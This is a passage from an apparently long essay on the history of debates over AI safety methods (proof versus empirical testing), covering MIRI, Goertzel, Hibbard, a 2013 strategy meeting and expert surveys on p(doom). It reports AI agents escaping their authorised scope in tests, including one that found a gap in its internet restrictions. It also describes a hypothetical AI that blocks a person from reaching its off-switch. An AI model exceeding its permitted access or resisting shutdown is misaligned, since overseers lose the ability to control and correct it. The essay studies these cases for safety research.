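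OpenAI released Astra that month and, in *GPT-6 Astra*, called it its "most aligned model". This claim rested partly on a new evaluation based on the Hugging Face incident. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a successor because the successor did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These events show that current training and testing were not enough to keep capable agents within their limits. The companies have not said how many comparable runs passed without trouble, so the events do not establish how often agents break out. Testing did catch the successor before the public could use it, but several of the breaches happened during tests. To observe a dangerous ability, a developer has to let the AI use it somewhere, and the safety of the test depends on the barrier around it.

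The incidents do not vindicate supporters of proof, because nobody knows how to prove that such agents will stay in scope. No proof failed in these cases, since the companies had not offered one.

Verified software that limits which machines an agent can contact is a more realistic aim, and it might have stopped the agent that found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access. It would have helped less in the tests that people set up incorrectly, because the proof applies only if somebody has connected the software to the right machines.

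## Why do the two sides judge each other's prospects so differently?

Experts still disagree widely about the danger of AI, although language models gave them all the same systems to study. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes its estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe from a list kept by PauseAI, a campaign group. They range from 0 per cent (LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100 per cent (Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that nobody has a standard method for calculating such a figure. People rely on theory and their own judgement about events that have never happened, so their estimates depend heavily on which kinds of argument they trust. The formal side and the learning side came to trust different kinds, although some of their leading figures had once worked together.

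### From partners to opponents

In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, which began with code from Novamente. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute. In the 2010 post that IEET republished, he says he never directed any research there apart from OpenCog. People occasionally discussed working in a more unified way, but they never did.

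The partnership weakened after Tyler Emerson handed leadership of the institute to Michael Vassar. The institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel later gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. This is only Goertzel's account, which he gives without bitterness. He praised the institute's annual Singularity Summits and enjoyed serving with Vassar on the board of another organisation, Humanity+.

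The hostility came mostly from readers. When Goertzel blogged about OpenCog, his AGI project, commenters told him they hoped it would fail so that he didn't kill everybody. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being completely sure an AI was safe was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel replied that people who avoid building beneficial AGI because of speculative fears are "killing my grandma", since AGI could help cure diseases. Both he and the commenter assumed they were right about the risk, which is what they disagreed about.

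In his 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser (Muehlhauser and Goertzel), Goertzel recalled commenters claiming the institute had "proved" that a human-level OpenCog would kill all humans. The institute had proved no such thing, and Goertzel specified that its leaders had not written these comments.

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had started criticising the institute years earlier, mainly over politics. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, objected to the institute's view that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were best able to handle the problem. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing five billion dollars, not on a researcher's desktop. He thought the corporations and governments that owned them would give the AIs values that served profit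 or power unless a public movement forced them to do otherwise. He also complained that the guidelines used words such as "good" and "mistaken" without defining them.

His second critique was mathematically weaker. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, questioned the institute's plan to prove that an AI's main goal would never change. He cited Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system leaves some true statements unprovable. But the theorem does not show that the statement the institute wanted to prove is unprovable. MIRI's later work on Löb's theorem identified a much more specific obstacle.

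Hibbard proposed that an AI should learn its values from expressions of human happiness. The institute mocked such proposals by imagining an AI that covers the universe with little smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would surely be at least as good as people at telling a human from a drawing. Later, in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), he similarly argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". The later argument over GPT-4 and human values was about the same distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it.

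Most AGI researchers did not argue with the institute. In his exchange with Muehlhauser the same year, Wang said this was "because people have not bothered to criticize" Friendly AI, not because it was beyond dispute. His own engagement was also limited. He could not get Bostrom's paper on goals, so he guessed at its assumptions, and he did not have time to review Muehlhauser's paper on machine ethics in detail.

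The institute had not made its case easy to follow. Goertzel complained that when he asked for the argument behind the Scary Idea, people told him to study Yudkowsky's blog posts until he found it. A reader of the exchange with Wang said Muehlhauser's jargon and links were alienating and might seem condescending.

### Who has to prove what?

Goertzel recalled a guest lecture that Anna Salamon of the institute gave in 2010, in a course he and his father taught at Rutgers University. He remembered her telling the students that a superhuman AGI would be almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it carefully on an explicit theory of friendliness. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly.

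Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it carefully. Salamon replied that the risk was still not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he had had almost the same argument with five other people connected with the institute, including Yudkowsky.

Salamon had retreated from claiming that disaster was probable to claiming that it was possible, a distinction Goertzel stressed in his 2010 post. Goertzel asked the institute to withdraw the claim that disaster was almost certain, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser said publicly that the view was common at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He promised to work through the argument and write up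 whatever he still believed.

Goertzel also relied on intuition. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his doubts about superintelligences with stupid goals, and said that if it came down to his intuition against somebody else's, he would probably follow his own.

Because there was so little evidence, conclusions depended heavily on who was expected to provide it. In their dispute about slowing down AGI research, Muehlhauser thought the builders should have to show that their systems were safe, while Wang thought the critics should have to show that they were dangerous. Two people who both put the risk of disaster at 10 per cent could therefore disagree about whether to stop the research.

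Despite their disputes, the two sides agreed on several basic claims. Muehlhauser began his dialogues with a list of statements that he said Goertzel, Wang and Hibbard all accepted, though Wang's agreement depended on what "AGI" meant. The list included that AGI was likely this century, that it might threaten humanity's existence, and that a good outcome would take careful effort.

### Security engineers and parents

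In the strategy conversation that MIRI recorded in 2013, Yudkowsky used computer security as his model of careful work. He said that security experts try to break the systems they invent, but people with ideas for Friendly AI almost never attack their own proposals. He said he had gone through about ten failed ideas before writing *Creating Friendly AI*, which by 2013 he also called "crap". In security, a single successful attack can defeat a design that has worked for years, so a record of good behaviour is weak evidence that a design is secure.

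Goertzel and Wang reasoned from child-rearing, where nobody expects a guarantee. Wang told Muehlhauser that he was after "empirical conclusions, not theorems", and such conclusions can have strong evidence behind them but never a proof. The child-rearing and security models both make sense in their original settings. People have to decide whether to have children without proof that they will turn out well, while a bank can't rely on burglars' upbringing to protect its money.

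One reader of Goertzel's dialogue thought that Yudkowsky's followers automatically imagined an AGI as a computer program, while people who thought like Goertzel imagined at least some AGIs as partly like a person. The reader added that Yudkowsky's followers tended to assume rather than argue that an AI would not be person-like enough.

Some of MIRI's critics did not think of AI as something to be raised. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the 2013 meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad. He did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. Amodei asked whether researchers should respond to the difficulty of predicting an AI by trying harder for formal guarantees or by turning to statistical ones, and Steinhardt preferred statistical ones.

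Yudkowsky trusted a statistical guarantee only under the conditions it covered. If someone has drawn a thousand good items from a barrel whose contents stay the same, the next item will very probably be good. But he expected a superintelligence to face conditions that no earlier test had included, and he doubted that testing could justify even 90 per cent confidence in it.

Muehlhauser compared building safe AI to sending a robot to Mars. Engineers test some parts, prove things about others, and add spare hardware in case something breaks. Steinhardt objected that a Mars mission is easier because space has so little in it. He wanted researchers not to rely entirely on proof, and Muehlhauser pointed out that the Mars engineers don't either.

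The two sides' different habits sometimes led them to answer different questions. Yudkowsky proposed the research problem of designing an AI that can rewrite itself but keeps a working off-switch. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly reads an input and must stop within a thousand steps if the input is a 1. He suspected that people who verify programs had already solved something similar.

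Steinhardt had been asking whether the program would obey its off switch. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting and asked whether the AI would let anyone reach the switch. For example, an AI whose goal is to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks could put its own hand in the way of a person reaching for the switch, because being switched off would leave the stack shorter. Steinhardt agreed that the AI would do this, but he thought researchers needed to solve several other problems first.

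They had also misunderstood each other about Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky said he had never considered it a big obstacle to building AI, and that the eventual theory of AI might avoid it altogether. He valued it as a "crisp" problem that other people could work on. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times, but thought he meant it was a small obstacle everyone would have to get past. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI could learn what to value. Steunebrink later cited the theorem as one of his reasons for turning away from proof, so at least one critic judged the formal programme partly by a problem its founder had chosen because other people could work on it.

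Karnofsky thought the whole problem was too hard for a small team trained by Yudkowsky. He wanted it to become an academic field like string theory, and expected researchers to make more progress once they had an AI they could "poke". Yudkowsky worried that open research on friendly AI would also teach people how to build AGI. He could not see how everyone could learn to make a safe AGI without somebody having made an unsafe one five years earlier. Muehlhauser said that MIRI was already trying to involve academics, so the disagreement may have been mainly about which academics to involve. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job.

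MIRI's distance from machine learning hurt its judgment of the field. At one point Yudkowsky said that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". But Yudkowsky was right about something more important, that AI researchers look first for methods that work, try to understand them only afterward, and use them anyway if understanding proves too hard. This is a fair description of how companies came to deploy language models that nobody fully understands.

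Despite these arguments, Steinhardt had the impression that they roughly agreed about how hard it would be to build a friendly AI and "disagreed about various sociological things". Karnofsky even suspected that he thought it would be harder than Yudkowsky did.

### Money and meetings

Funders and conference organisers did not always keep the two sides apart. The Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $196,650 for Steunebrink's work on experience-based AI. In his project summary, Steunebrink described mathematical proofs of AI safety as "not proving much at all". According to Kumar, Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, which Karnofsky had helped to found, funded the grant programme.

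MIRI still hosted Steunebrink, who presented parts of his method for teaching values at its series of talks and workshops on robust and beneficial AI in Berkeley, California, from 27 May to 17 June 2016. One workshop covered how an AI could fail in ways that people would notice, and another covered how to specify what people want from it. Steunebrink also presented parts of his method at that summer's AGI conference. Hibbard had already recommended the AGI conferences to Muehlhauser as a place to publish safety research and attract young researchers to it.

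### What the surveys found

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people with experience in AI, and 111 replied. The respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each group's average.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
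|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters, one describing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. But 77 per cent of all respondents agreed with the last statement, so most sceptics did not dismiss the subject.

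Field also found that the least worried people knew the least about safety research. For example, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard the term and knew no more. This is the usual name for the argument about shared intermediate goals that Muehlhauser put to Wang. (Field's summary says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which does not fit the detailed results.)

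Field concludes that safety researchers should begin by explaining their basic concepts. That may help, but the survey cannot show that ignorance causes the lack of worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The sample is also weak, because nine in ten people contacted did not reply and about ten respondents at most were safety researchers. Most of those researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field also worked.

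Field's two clusters do not match the two sides of this dispute either. Goertzel and Wang expect an AGI to have its own goals and to develop like a child, so on that question they are closer to Yudkowsky than to people who see AI as a tool. Many of Wang's colleagues paid no attention to Friendly AI, perhaps partly because they knew little about it, but Goertzel had known the institute's people and arguments for years.

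In a survey for a 2025 panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Similarly, only 27 per cent in Field's survey thought existing methods could. But such doubts do not distinguish the two sides, because the builders of OpenCog and NARS and the theorists at MIRI had all expected AGI to need something else.

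In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues analysed the safety community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another and combine moral convictions with claims to knowledge. The comments on Goertzel's blog fit this description, since some readers had come to treat an unpublished argument as a proof. But a community can also reinforce true beliefs in this way, so the study does not show whether the safety community is right about the danger.

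### Do motives explain it?

Goertzel suspected that his opponents' confidence came from a love of mathematics. He called the arguments for probabilistic reasoning "beautiful pieces of math" that only inspired "individuals of a certain cast of mind". He also wondered whether the institute had avoided writing out the case for the Scary Idea because its staff already sensed the flaws in it. Hibbard suspected that the institute's advice served its own interests. He read the advice as implying that the institute had to build AI before anyone else did, and that the public should give it money and time.

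A taste for mathematics influenced what MIRI worked on. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that MIRI chose technical research partly because it attracted cleverer people than strategy research did and got more attention from academics. But this taste does not explain MIRI's fear of AI, because MIRI became more pessimistic when it later moved away from the mathematics. Yudkowsky had also once argued for reaching superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and by Muehlhauser's account he then made "a complete U-Turn", which people who reason only to protect their own projects seldom do.

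The people who build AGI are just as open to suspicion, because they have every incentive to believe that their work is safe. Goertzel had a company and a project to defend, and he admitted that it annoyed him to hear that his success would destroy humanity. He also said he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that this was likely. Muehlhauser hoped that a few leading AGI researchers might change their minds, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left the American atomic bomb project for reasons of conscience.

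Field's figures only slightly support this suspicion. People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but there were few of them in the sample. Safety researchers, whose careers depend on the risks being real, were by far the least likely to say so. Goertzel could also name people who rejected the Scary Idea but weren't building AGI themselves, including Hanson and Bostrom.

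Different expectations about how quickly AI will develop explain more of the disagreement than motives do, and people on both sides said so. In 2003, during a mailing-list discussion of Hibbard's first critique, Goertzel suggested that these expectations were a key difference between the participants. Ten years later Yudkowsky said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat bigger than the last, that people could plot on "neat charts". Karnofsky thought there would be many opportunities to test AI before anyone had to trust it with a goal and let it act. People who expect many small failures will want to experiment and learn from them, but that approach won't work if the first serious failure leaves no chance to recover, so anyone who expects such a failure will want a theory beforehand.

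Amodei thought the 2013 argument depended most on transparency, meaning how easily people could see what an AI was thinking and planning. If they could read its plans, they could reject a dangerous one before the AI carried it out. Yudkowsky expected this to be very hard, but he said if friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he thought, transparency would be the reason.
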